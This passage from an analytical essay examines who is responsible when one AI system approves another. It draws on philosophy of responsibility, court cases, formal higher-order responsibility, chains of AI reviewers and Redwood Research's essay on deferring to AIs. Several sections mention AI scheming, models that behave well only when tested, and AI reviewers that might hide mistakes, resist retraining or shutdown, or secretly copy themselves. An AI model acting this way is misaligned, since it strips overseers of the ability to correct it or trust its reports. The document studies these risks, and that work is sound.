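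Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A simple robot that finds objects and drops them in a bucket pursues a goal. A more advanced agent pursues its goal within rules. A supervised agent also works under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct and respond by defending or changing it. According to the summary in *Instrumental Robots*, Nyholm places current automated systems in the supervised group and concludes that they act together with the people who supervise them. On this view, questions about responsibility should focus on the partnership, in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does.

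Nyholm's account partly fits the company's arrangement, because people gave the reviewer its task and its list of topics, and they can retrain or replace it. It fits less well because nobody supervises individual acceptances under AI approval, and because Nyholm was writing mainly about cars. A reviewer that can reply to objections in writing and revise its conclusions does some of what he reserves for responsible agents. This makes it harder to describe the reviewer as a junior partner, though it doesn't make the reviewer an appropriate target for blame.

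Even if people are always responsible, it may not be obvious which people. Nyholm begins with two crashes in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that its customer was always in control. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that Nyholm's approach runs into trouble when many people are involved but are not obviously collaborating, and that worries about gaps are still justified in such cases. For example, the directors, the engineers who built the reviewer and the researchers who designed the successor's tests may never have discussed what they were doing together. Records of who supervises the reviewer would meet part of the objection.

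### Taking responsibility by saying so

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology has created a gap in responsibility. He therefore disagrees with both the pessimists, who want to scale back or halt AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who look for ways to bridge it. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice. It already includes several ways of holding people to account, such as demanding reasons from them, criticising their character and imposing sanctions, and one may suit a case where another doesn't.

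If responsibility stays with those who delegate, shareholders, employees and regulators can question, criticise and remove directors who let one AI system approve another, without waiting for a new theory of responsibility. They can do so only if they have the power and the will. The argument is only as strong as the existing practices it relies on, and few institutions have any experience of questioning a board about such approvals. Finding out whether delegators escape blame in practice requires experiments and court records.

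A company might try to settle in advance who is responsible by having someone volunteer to take the blame. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something like this for autonomous weapons in 2015. As a condition of holding the post, a sufficiently senior commander would write a "blank check" accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that this can't work. If the commander was at fault, people may blame her whether or not she made a declaration. A declaration can't make blame fitting if she wasn't at fault, just as announcing that you deserve to be hated doesn't make it true. The same goes for punishment, because a criminal conviction also expresses blame.

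Kiener thinks people can take on answerability instead. A person who says that she hereby makes herself answerable acquires a duty to explain that she wouldn't otherwise have had, much as a patient gives a surgeon permission by saying so. She can do this before or after the harm. In a later book, Kiener (2025) develops a related idea of strict moral answerability, using the puzzle of the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

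A director could therefore make herself answerable for every model that the reviewer accepts, and the families of anyone injured would know whom to question. But the declaration would oblige her to explain the decision without giving her any new information about it. She could tell the families why she trusted the reviewer, but not why it accepted the successor, unless the company had kept evidence that she understood. Kiener himself warns that such declarations may have limited effect.

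### What the law asks of a delegator

Lawyers were dealing with people who act through others long before philosophers began to worry about learning machines. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on autonomous weapons, makes the same point about people who direct others to do harm. Four legal models are relevant to delegation, and they have quite different requirements.

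| Legal model | What it requires | Who bears the consequences | Does it show culpability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee commits a wrong closely connected with the job | The employer | No |
| Duty that survives delegation | The delegator has a special duty, and whoever takes over the task performs it carelessly | The delegator | No |
| *United States v. Park* | An officer had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to | The officer personally | Not necessarily |
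| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A company carelessly gives misleading information, and a customer reasonably relies on it and loses money | The company | It shows carelessness by the company, not by any particular person |

Vicarious liability is the most familiar legal rule that holds those who delegate responsible. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone while working, his employer must pay even if it chose, trained and supervised him perfectly. But the rule requires the driver to have committed a wrong, and an AI reviewer is not a legal person that can commit one. A court could hold the company liable under this rule if a human employee had tested the reviewer carelessly. The rule would cover the reviewer's own mistake only if a court extended it or a legislature changed it.

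The comparison with commanders has a similar problem in the law of war. A superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that this doctrine assumes a relationship between people, and that controlling a soldier is different from controlling a weapon. Himmelreich's moral argument can still hold, since it depends on the commander's control over a risk, but lawyers can't apply the doctrine by simply treating the weapon as a subordinate.

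Some duties stay with a person even after they hire a competent contractor to carry them out. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, because its duty was to see that care was taken, not just to choose a careful contractor. Lord Sumption confined such duties mainly to vulnerable people whom the defendant had already taken into its care. Strangers whom the successor endangers have no such relationship with the company. Liability also required the contractor to have been negligent, which raises the same difficulty as vicarious liability. A legislature could still create a duty of this kind for AI developers. It would suit the delegation argument well, because developers would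 still owe the duty after handing over the work.

*United States v. Park* (1975) is the clearest example of a court holding an executive responsible for work he had delegated. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Federal inspectors found signs of rats in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore one. Park said that he had asked his staff about Baltimore, learned that a vice-president was dealing with it, and didn't see what more he could usefully do. A jury convicted him on five counts under the federal food and drug law, and the court fined him $50 on each.

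The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to show that he had intended the violation or taken part in it. An executive could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. The Philadelphia inspection counted against Park because it had put him on notice that he couldn't rely on his system of delegation.

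The Justices disagreed about whether the case showed fault. Potter Stewart, writing for the three dissenters, thought that a jury had to find at least negligence and that the trial judge hadn't made this clear. So a conviction under *Park* doesn't prove carelessness, though Park himself was perhaps careless. The doctrine also applies only to offences that don't require intent. A legislature would have to create such an offence before prosecutors could use the doctrine against the head of an AI company because a model was wrongly accepted.

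In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a low-stakes case, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. The policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund him. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

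The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a useful answer to a company that says "the reviewer decided". It would help people harmed by the successor less than it helped Moffatt, because he had relied on what the chatbot wrote and they would not have relied on anything the reviewer wrote. They would have to prove ordinary negligence, probably in how the company chose or tested the reviewer.

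Criminal law ties liability more closely to culpability, so it applies to fewer delegators. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that under UK law an accessory must have intentionally encouraged or assisted a crime. A director who votes to let an AI system make approval decisions because she thinks it will catch more dangerous models does not have that intent. Krook studies AI agents that hire people to carry out crimes, including agents that break the law while pursuing a user's lawful goal. He proposes holding developers liable for public harm and systemic risks without proof of fault.

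Kiener gives reasons to be wary of such strict liability for commanders. Strict liability usually covers minor offences that carry little stigma, and it usually falls on whoever gains most from a dangerous activity, but commanders aren't the ones who gain most. The second reason favours strict liability for an AI company, because the company expects to gain from using its model sooner. A strict duty on the company to compensate people therefore seems easier to defend than strict criminal liability for its safety officer. That duty would leave open whether anyone at the company had done wrong.

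### Responsibility for the gap itself

Even if nobody is directly responsible for an unsafe acceptance, somebody may still be responsible for setting up the process so that nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with an academic conference. If a member of the programme committee doesn't review a paper assigned to her, she is responsible for the missing review. If nobody was assigned the paper, no member is responsible, but the chair is responsible for the fact that no member is.

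Jiang and Naumov use "responsible" in a narrow sense. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever the agents after her did. In their model, *n* agents act once each in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones chose. The choice of agent *i* is *vᵢ*, and γ is a rule that says which combinations of choices are acceptable. In slightly simplified notation:

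Resp¹(*i*) = ¬γ ∧ ∃*vᵢ* ∀*vᵢ₊₁* … ∀*vₙ* γ

This means that the rule was broken, and that agent *i* had some choice that would have kept it whatever the later agents chose, given what the earlier agents had actually done. There is a gap if the rule was broken and no agent meets this condition:

Gap¹ = ¬γ ∧ ¬Resp¹(1) ∧ … ∧ ¬Resp¹(*n*)

Second-order responsibility has the same form, with the gap in place of the broken rule:

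Resp²(*i*) = Gap¹ ∧ ∃*vᵢ* ∀*vᵢ₊₁* … ∀*vₙ* ¬Gap¹

An agent is second-order responsible if there was a responsibility gap and she could have guaranteed that there wouldn't be one. If nobody is second-order responsible, there is a second-order gap, for which somebody may be third-order responsible, and so on.

In the main example, factories A and B each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river. A chooses first and dumps its pollutant, so B can no longer save the fish. A could not have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped its own pollutant. Neither factory is therefore responsible in the first-order sense. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A could have prevented this gap in responsibility, so A is second-order responsible.

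Jiang and Naumov prove that if the rule can be satisfied at all, then whenever *n* agents break it, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. They also show that checking whether a scheme is free of gaps up to a given order gets computationally harder as the order rises. A company with three or four approval steps can still check them by hand.

Applying the definition to a board takes an extra premise, because Jiang and Naumov set aside the debate about whether machines are moral agents. If the reviewer counts as one of the agents, it is directly responsible because it could have rejected the successor, and there is no gap. Someone who thinks that software can't be responsible has to keep the reviewer in the sequence but look for a responsible agent only among the people.

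With that change, let *b* mean that the board adopts AI approval, *r* that the reviewer would accept an unsafe successor, and *o* that the safety officer would accept it if the decision were hers. The company accepts an unsafe model in this case:

(*b* ∧ *r*) ∨ (¬*b* ∧ *o*)

If the board adopts AI approval and the AI reviewer accepts an unsafe model, the officer can't prevent it. The board couldn't have guaranteed a safe result by keeping the decision with her, since she might have accepted the model too. So no person is directly responsible. But the board is second-order responsible, because keeping the decision with her would have guaranteed that a person was responsible for any unsafe acceptance.

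The result depends heavily on which options the model includes. If the board could also choose not to use any successor, it could have guaranteed that no unsafe successor was accepted, so it would be directly responsible and the gap would disappear. But it would also be directly responsible whenever a careful safety officer made an honest mistake. This kind of responsibility has little to do with blame, because the formula doesn't account for what anyone knew or how careful they were. It treats an officer who signs without reading the same as one who studies the case for a month, because both could have refused.

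The definition is more useful for designing an approval process than for judging the people in it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe American states where a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. Neither can save him alone, so neither is directly responsible if he is executed and turns out to be innocent. A company would create the same gap if it required both its safety officer and its chief executive to agree before anyone could stop a model. If either could stop it alone, both would be responsible for letting it through. Jiang and Naumov warn that this can lead each person to leave the matter to the other, but each would still have the power to act.

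### When reviewers approve reviewers

The delegation argument is easiest to accept when the directors choose a reviewer and that reviewer accepts a model. But a company that hands over more of its research may let reviewers choose their own replacements. Suppose people examine and accept a reviewer, R1. A year later R1 accepts its successor, R2, which then accepts R3, and R3 accepts a model that injures people.

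The directors tested R1, but they know R3 only through two reviewers' judgements, one of which came from a system they never tested either. To put invented numbers on this, suppose each acceptance has a 95 per cent chance of producing a reviewer that is fit for the job, provided the reviewer before it was fit, and that an unfit reviewer never accepts a fit one. The chance that the current reviewer is fit is then:

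after *k* acceptances = 0.95ᵏ

If each acceptance in a chain of AI reviewers independently has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that every acceptance so far was correct is 95 per cent for R1, the first reviewer, 86 per cent for R3, 60 per cent after ten acceptances and 36 per cent after twenty. The true figures could be higher if each reviewer judges better than the last. They could also be lower, because if R1 can't recognise a model that behaves well only in tests, it may accept an R2 that has learned to do that.

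The directors therefore know less and less about the reviewer that is actually making decisions. They may have a good excuse for not knowing about R3's flaw, and so be less culpable for its particular mistake. But the growing risk is easy to foresee. Anyone who starts a chain like this without planning to check it knows better than someone who delegates a single decision that something will probably go wrong at some point. So the directors may have little excuse for letting the chain run so long unexamined.

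Himmelreich's account is harder to apply to long chains. The directors still control whether the chain starts, so in his sense they control the risk. But he does not say how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk that a commander answers for. If R3's mistake was very unlikely and the directors had taken sensible precautions, saying that they answer for "whatever might follow" adds little. Nyholm's partnership also becomes weaker, because people may no longer really be managing what R3 does by the time it is at work. A director could still declare herself answerable, as Kiener proposes, but she could explain less to anyone who asked.

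Control also passes between people. By the time R3 accepts the dangerous model, the directors who accepted R1 may have retired. Their replacements never chose any reviewer, but if they can restore human approval and don't, they must answer for that decision. Under the formal definition, if the new board could have restored human approval, it alone is second-order responsible. The old board isn't, because even if it had kept human approval, the new board could have abandoned it later. If the old board made the delegation irreversible, the new board had no choice, so nobody is second-order responsible, and the old board is third-order responsible for that gap.

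Most people would probably blame the old board somewhat even when its successors could have changed course. The definition doesn't account for this blame because it is based on what people could have guaranteed. But it does cover an especially serious kind of delegation, the kind that later boards cannot undo. A company might reach that point without any vote, for instance by dismissing everyone able to judge a safety case.

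Liability need not weaken along the chain. A statute could make the company pay for harm from any model it uses, however many reviewers stood between the directors and the model. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, prosecutors would look at who had the authority to prevent the violation when it happened, so the duty would pass to each new chief executive along with the job. She might plead that she was powerless because nobody could follow R3's reasoning any longer. The plea would be stronger if she had inherited the situation than if she had helped create it, but it wouldn't protect the company from having to pay. After enough generations, the company could owe compensation for a harm that no living person had foreseen, chosen or been able to prevent.

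### The first acceptance

When people authorise an AI model to accept other models, they make a binding decision that it is safe enough for a use that could do great damage. Authorising an AI approver is therefore itself an acceptance decision, made by people about the approver.

If another AI system chose the reviewer, somebody would still have had to give that system its authority. Companies' published rules leave final acceptance to people, so any authority an AI system holds must originally come from people, however long the chain of delegation. Those people might grant it carelessly, or give it up gradually by leaving many files unread, but no AI system can legitimately grant it to itself.

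The view that responsibility stays with delegators requires a human decision at the start, because otherwise there would be no delegator to hold responsible. It also requires the people making that decision to examine the evidence. If the directors authorise R1 on another AI system's recommendation, without studying the evidence, they have let that system choose the delegate. Unlike the garage owner, they would not know how often their machine makes mistakes.

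Opponents of AI approval must also concede that it doesn't remove people entirely when a board has authorised the reviewer. The people who authorised it made a dangerous decision deliberately and can be asked to defend it. That doesn't prove they are culpable for each model the reviewer later accepts, and opponents can still argue that one human decision is too few for all the models that follow.

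The human decision also becomes harder as it moves earlier. A safety officer who examines the successor has a specific model and specific tests to consider. Directors who examine R1 have to judge how it will treat safety cases not yet written for models not yet built, and a mistake about R1 may affect every acceptance it makes. An expiry date like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues want for standing instructions to AI agents would make people revisit that judgment, but it would be of little use unless it fell before R1 chose its own replacement.

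## The arguments that an accountable human approver is unnecessary

The writers discussed so far disagree about who should be accountable for an AI approval, but they all assume that some person or company should be. Other writers think a company may reasonably give up an accountable approver if an AI system decides much better or much faster. Still others would keep the accountability but drop the human, because they think an AI system could itself answer for its decisions, pay compensation for its mistakes and be penalized.

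### What is bad about a responsibility gap

In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs asked why anyone should worry about responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame. Anyone who objects to these gaps has to explain what is bad about them. Königs considers the two worries he takes to be most important, that gaps have bad consequences and that they break the rules of just war, and he thinks neither should trouble us much. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, treats the view that gaps exist but needn't concern us as separate from the view that there are no gaps.

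The rules of war don't apply to an AI company, so the case against requiring a human approver for acceptance decisions rests on consequences. Suppose human approvers would let through three harmful models in a decade and an AI reviewer only one. An inquiry finds and dismisses a careless officer after each of the three disasters, but finds nobody to blame after the AI reviewer's mistake. Anyone who insists on a human approver has to explain why having a person to blame justifies the harm to the victims of the two extra disasters.

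This question is hard for anyone who thinks accountability gaps are bad in themselves. It is easier for someone who thinks fear of punishment makes approvers careful, because they can deny that human approvers would do worse. But that is a claim about error rates, and evidence could show it to be false. The argument from legitimacy is less vulnerable to such evidence, because it holds that the people at risk are owed a say even if they would be safer without one.

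### Tragic choices

John Danaher, who warned in 2016 about frustrated wishes to punish, has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which two obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients wrongs somebody, or at least feels that she has, whichever patient she saves. Danaher describes three ways in which people cope:

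- They persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which is comforting but false.
- They make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which can be admirable but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame.
- They delegate it, which usually moves the distress to someone else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to.

A machine changes the third option because, as far as anyone knows, it feels no distress. Danaher concludes that we can sometimes spare everyone the burden of a tragic choice by giving it to a machine, provided we then stop looking for a person to blame. He limits this to tragic choices and to machines we have good reason to think are reliable and take account of the conflicting values. He also wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice really is tragic.

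Accepting the successor model is partly a tragic choice. If the model would speed up medical research, refusing it may lead to some people's deaths, and accepting it may lead to others'. But much of the safety officer's work concerns a question of fact, such as whether the successor behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Danaher borrows a distinction between the two from Bernard Williams. If I think I married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, I give up my old belief without regret. The officer's factual question is of this kind. Danaher's argument therefore covers only the trade-off between risk and benefit, which is the part of the decision the public has the best claim to make.

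Danaher also considers the objection that people remain responsible for choosing to delegate. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that a delegator loses no responsibility. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. Their decision to use an arbitrator may be blameless even if the arbitrator's division is open to criticism. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it. The comparison doesn't fit an AI company very well, because both farmers agreed to the arbitrator and must live with the result, whereas the people whom the successor endangers did not agree to the delegation.

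Another worry is "agency laundering", in which someone uses a machine to hide their own part in a harm. Danaher discusses the claim that Facebook did this by blaming the complexity of its automated system after the system offered advertisers antisemitic categories. He answers that if nobody should be blamed for a tragic choice, using a machine hides nothing important, but he concedes that people may falsely claim their choices were tragic. A company that profits from accepting its own model has a motive to make that claim. As a review on the legal site Jotwell notes, Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than legal liability, so a legislature could accept much of his argument and still make the company pay.

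### Deferring when time is short

The argument for AI approval that bears most directly on AI companies is about speed. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what a developer should do if it has very little time before a less careful rival builds something dangerous. "Deferring" here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. This includes AI approval, because the first systems given this authority would decide whether to build more capable ones and defer to them in turn.

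Human approvers would become a bottleneck. Redwood Research imagines thousands of AI systems or more, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. If a safety officer took a month to review a model, the systems would wait about four years of their own working time. The officer might also lack the background to follow the systems' work. If the developer can't get more time, Redwood Research thinks full deference to the AI systems is probably the best strategy available, though its essay doesn't try to prove this.

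The essay's conditions for deference to go well are demanding:

- The systems must not be scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while they pursue goals of their own.
- They must accept correction and shutdown through an official human process, and must not manipulate the people in charge.
- They need judgement about as good as that of the best human experts, including on questions of strategy where nobody can check the answers.
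- They must stay aligned through what would be decades of human work.
- They should be only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

AI systems need not be perfect at the start. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation is good enough to make the next one safer and wiser. If this happens, a long chain of AI reviewers could become more trustworthy as it goes on, instead of accumulating errors as one reviewer accepts another. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. It tentatively estimates that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a little lead time, such as a month, which might still leave almost a 10 per cent chance of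 failure.

Redwood Research says that deferring in a rush poses "huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. It also mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and that their systems don't behave differently when they notice a test. The second assumption sets aside the flaw in the successor's safety case, so a company couldn't use the essay to justify AI approval of the successor until it had solved that problem by other means. Redwood Research allows that with too little time left, deferring even to systems that are probably scheming might make sense as a last resort, betting that every alternative is worse.

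Under Redwood Research's plan, people would keep control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the systems would remain answerable to a group of people or an institution that people run. Redwood Research also thinks it may be better for people to keep the final decisions on overall strategy. Danaher proposes nearly the reverse, giving machines some of the hardest conflicts of value. Under Redwood Research's plan, somebody could still be held accountable for the decision to defer, and could try to reverse it. But reversing it would depend on the systems' cooperation, because the essay defines full deference to mean that people could not control the systems if they turned out to be badly misaligned.

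Deferring to AI systems wouldn't necessarily restrain a reckless company either. Redwood Research points out that a company's leaders might ignore their AI systems' advice to slow down, or instruct the systems to proceed as fast as possible. A human approver under the same leaders would face similar pressure.

### The case for an AI veto

Better accuracy is the simplest reason to prefer an AI reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people wrongly accept 3 per cent of the unsafe models they review and an AI system wrongly accepts 1 per cent. If the company must choose one of them, accuracy favours the AI system. But the company could require both to approve. An unsafe model would then get through only if both made a mistake, which can't happen more often than the AI system makes one:

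chance that both accept an unsafe model ≤ min(3%, 1%) = 1%

This holds however closely their mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, both accept an unsafe model only 0.03 per cent of the time. If every model that fools the AI system also fools the people, the figure is 1 per cent, the same as for the AI system alone. It stays at 1 per cent even if the people stop reading and sign everything. But the AI system's own error rate has to remain at 1 per cent, so the company mustn't install a cheaper, weaker reviewer on the grounds that a person will check the case afterwards.

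Accuracy alone therefore supports giving the AI system a veto but not removing the human one, because adding a second approver can't increase the share of unsafe models that the company accepts. To justify sole AI approval, a company has to show that the human veto's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

One drawback is that two approvers reject more safe models than one does. Suppose people reject 10 per cent of safe models and the AI system rejects 5 per cent.

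| Who must approve | Unsafe models accepted | Safe models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 3% | 10% |
| AI system only | 1% | 5% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 0.03% | 14.5% |
| Both, whatever the relation between mistakes | 0–1% | 10–15% |

Compared with sole AI approval, the joint rule rejects another 5 to 10 per cent of safe models. Rejecting a safe model can be dangerous, for instance if the company keeps using an older, less safe model. The company could let rejected models be resubmitted, but that weakens the protection. If the AI system judged each submission independently, an unsafe model submitted three times would have almost a 3 per cent chance of getting past the AI system.

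The other drawback of human review is delay, and Redwood Research's case depends mainly on it. Suppose that one submitted model in twenty is unsafe, that mistakes are independent and that human review adds 30 days. The chance that a submission leads to a wrongful acceptance is then 0.05 per cent under sole AI approval and 0.0015 per cent under the joint rule, so the review prevents about one wrongful acceptance in every 2,000 submissions. If each day of waiting added more than about 0.0016 percentage points to the risk of an equally bad accident at a rival company, the review would do more harm than good. An added daily risk of that size is plausible in a close race between companies.

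If the 1 per cent figure is right, the case for full deference could be quite strong, but that figure is the hardest part to know. Suppose the AI system and the human reviewers would each accept half of all unsafe models, because many such models behave well only in tests, but would still make their mistakes independently. Human review would then prevent a wrongful acceptance about once in 80 submissions, and the daily risk from waiting would have to be about 26 times higher to cancel the benefit. If the same misleading tests fooled both every time, human review would prevent nothing and even a short delay would be wasted.

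A company that wants to drop the human veto therefore needs to know how often its AI reviewer is wrong, how often people would catch its mistakes, and what would be lost by waiting for human approval. Redwood Research writes that it is very uncertain about how to estimate the chance that deference would go well. It also describes partial deference, in which AI systems have full authority over some tasks and not others. A company could let the AI reviewer decide alone on matters where people would quickly notice a mistake and could undo it, and keep the human veto for models like the successor.

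### Responsible agents that aren't people

The discussion so far assumes that only people and their organisations can be accountable. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, questions this by comparing AI systems with organisations such as companies and states. For List, an agent is something that has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on both. He argues that a well-organised company meets this test, and could even be seen as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. An AI reviewer arguably meets the test too, since it forms a view of a safety case and accepts or rejects the model accordingly.

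List uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster to show why it might matter whether an AI system can itself be responsible. If the courts could not find enough fault in any individual, they might have held the ferry company itself responsible and taken some of its assets or its permission to operate. He thinks we might similarly hold a sufficiently autonomous AI system responsible for harm that its makers were not to blame for. A person's parents helped make her who she is, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what she does as an adult. List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses the makers, and he expects their responsibility to vary from case to case.

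He would not let companies use autonomous AI for high-stakes decisions on this basis alone. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his article, he thinks regulators should allow it only if the system is designed to be moral or an agreement transfers liability to fill any gap. The comment objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. For an acceptance decision, a liability agreement would probably make the company liable, and the law could make the company pay without one.

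The comparison between AI systems and companies is also weaker for punishment. A fine on a ferry company costs its shareholders money, and its managers may lose their jobs, so people inside the company have a reason to improve its safety procedures. An AI reviewer contains no people who could respond this way. List notes that AI systems can be more autonomous than organisations because they need no human members, but this also makes it harder to see how a penalty would change their behaviour.

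### What it would take to hold an AI system to account

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and assign as it finds useful, without settling what AI systems really are. Maritime law already does something like this. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. The court doesn't have to decide that the ship is conscious. The paper suggests treating some AI agents the same way, particularly those whose owners have died or can't be found.

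The AI reviewer would need a stable identity to answer for a decision, so that investigators could be sure they were questioning the same system that accepted the successor. Leibo and colleagues suggest official registration or a cryptographic identifier. The reviewer would also need to give truthful reasons, which registration can't guarantee.

An AI reviewer would need money to pay for damage it caused. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that would cover the damage an AI agent might do. The idea comes from Roman law, in which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, called a *peculium*, for doing business. A digital version could get money to victims quickly. But the Roman fund also limited what the owner had to pay. If a reviewer with a fund of $100 million accepted a model that did $10 billion of damage, and the law capped the company's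 liability at the fund, the victims would get one per cent of what they had lost. For dangerous models, the fund would have to supplement the company's liability rather than replace it.

An AI reviewer could be sanctioned only if it couldn't escape the penalty. A person can't easily change her fingerprints or her friends, but a sanctioned AI agent might copy itself and start again under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that agents should need a registration to do business, and that a court could withdraw it. They also describe penalties that spread through an agent's relationships. If a reviewer accepted a dangerous model, the agents supervising that reviewer might face extra monitoring, and any new reviewer it had approved might inherit its bad reputation.

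Such arrangements make most sense for agents without an owner. The company owns its reviewer, and it has more money and is easier to find than any fund it might set up. AI personhood would therefore add little to the accountability of an ordinary acceptance decision. It could become more useful if, after many generations of reviewers, the company no longer existed but its reviewers were still accepting models for others.

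### Whether an AI system should have something to lose

Even an AI reviewer with a registration and a bank account might not care about losing them. This is the problem DeBardeleben describes as the accountability asymmetry. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about future AI systems that have their own goals and can plan as well as people can. If such a system's goals differ from its owner's, it expects the owner to shut it down or reprogram it. The threat of punishment does little to deter it, because it expects to lose everything anyway.

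They propose giving these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, people and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma if the systems lack these rights. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Trade changes this because both sides expect to gain from future exchanges. People might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and a system that expected many more such exchanges would have a reason not to destroy its trading partner. In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger guive similarly argues that an AI system with wages and savings would put them at risk by joining a revolt.

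DeBardeleben raises the objection that a system with something to lose may hide its mistakes to avoid losing it. An AI reviewer with a fund may also resist retraining that would stop it from spending the money on its present goals. A human officer faces similar temptations, but an AI might also be able to help design its successor or secretly copy itself to another computer.

Salib and Goldstein's account suggests that property doesn't create the motive to resist, because any system whose goals differ from its owner's already has a reason to avoid shutdown. They cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. On this view, property at least gives such a system a peaceful way to achieve some of its goals. This is a reasonable argument about how to live alongside AI systems that nobody has managed to align, but a poor one for letting such a system approve models,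 since a reviewer that people have to bargain with may accept whichever successor suits its own goals.

The threat of losing property, like the threat of punishing an officer, fails if a catastrophe leaves nobody to carry it out. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein don't think people and AI systems could rely on a contract not to destroy each other.

Leibo and colleagues argue instead that a sanction doesn't have to work through fear. It can also remove a faulty system from use or give corrective feedback so that the system makes fewer mistakes later. If a reviewer wrongly accepted a model, the company could retrain it, even if the reviewer felt no fear and owned no property. But the company can do this without treating the reviewer as a person, and correction comes too late if the accepted model has already caused severe harm.

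The two ways of doing without an accountable human also conflict. Redwood Research wants AI systems that accept correction and shutdown without trying to obstruct them, but deterrence requires a system that minds losing something. Engineers might try to build a reviewer that cared about its fund but didn't mind being retrained, although it would have to stay indifferent to retraining even when retraining threatened the fund. Redwood Research mentions one speculative option, which is to pay for good work from AI systems that have different preferences. It says that how payment would produce good work on tasks nobody can check is unclear, and that the arrangement could end in revolt.

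## Whether a human signature reflects a human judgement

The arguments for a human approver assume that she judges the case herself. The threat of punishment is supposed to make her read it, and she should be able to tell a parliamentary committee why she found it convincing. If she signs whatever the AI reviewer recommends, requiring a human signature puts a person's name on the file but adds very little human judgement.

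Whether a signature reflects human judgement also matters to people who would accept AI approval. A board that openly lets an AI reviewer approve models can test the reviewer and limit what it may approve, but a board that wrongly believes its safety officer studies every case has no reason to do either.

There is reason to expect examined approval to decay, because people in charge tend to ratify what their subordinates propose when the subordinates prepare both the options and the recommendation. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 work on formal and real authority for this tendency. If the recommendations are usually good, a busy officer also learns that checking them rarely changes anything.

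### How much of the work people see

By Anthropic's count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by that month interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produced. Waiting for people also slows the work, since Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle until somebody responds.

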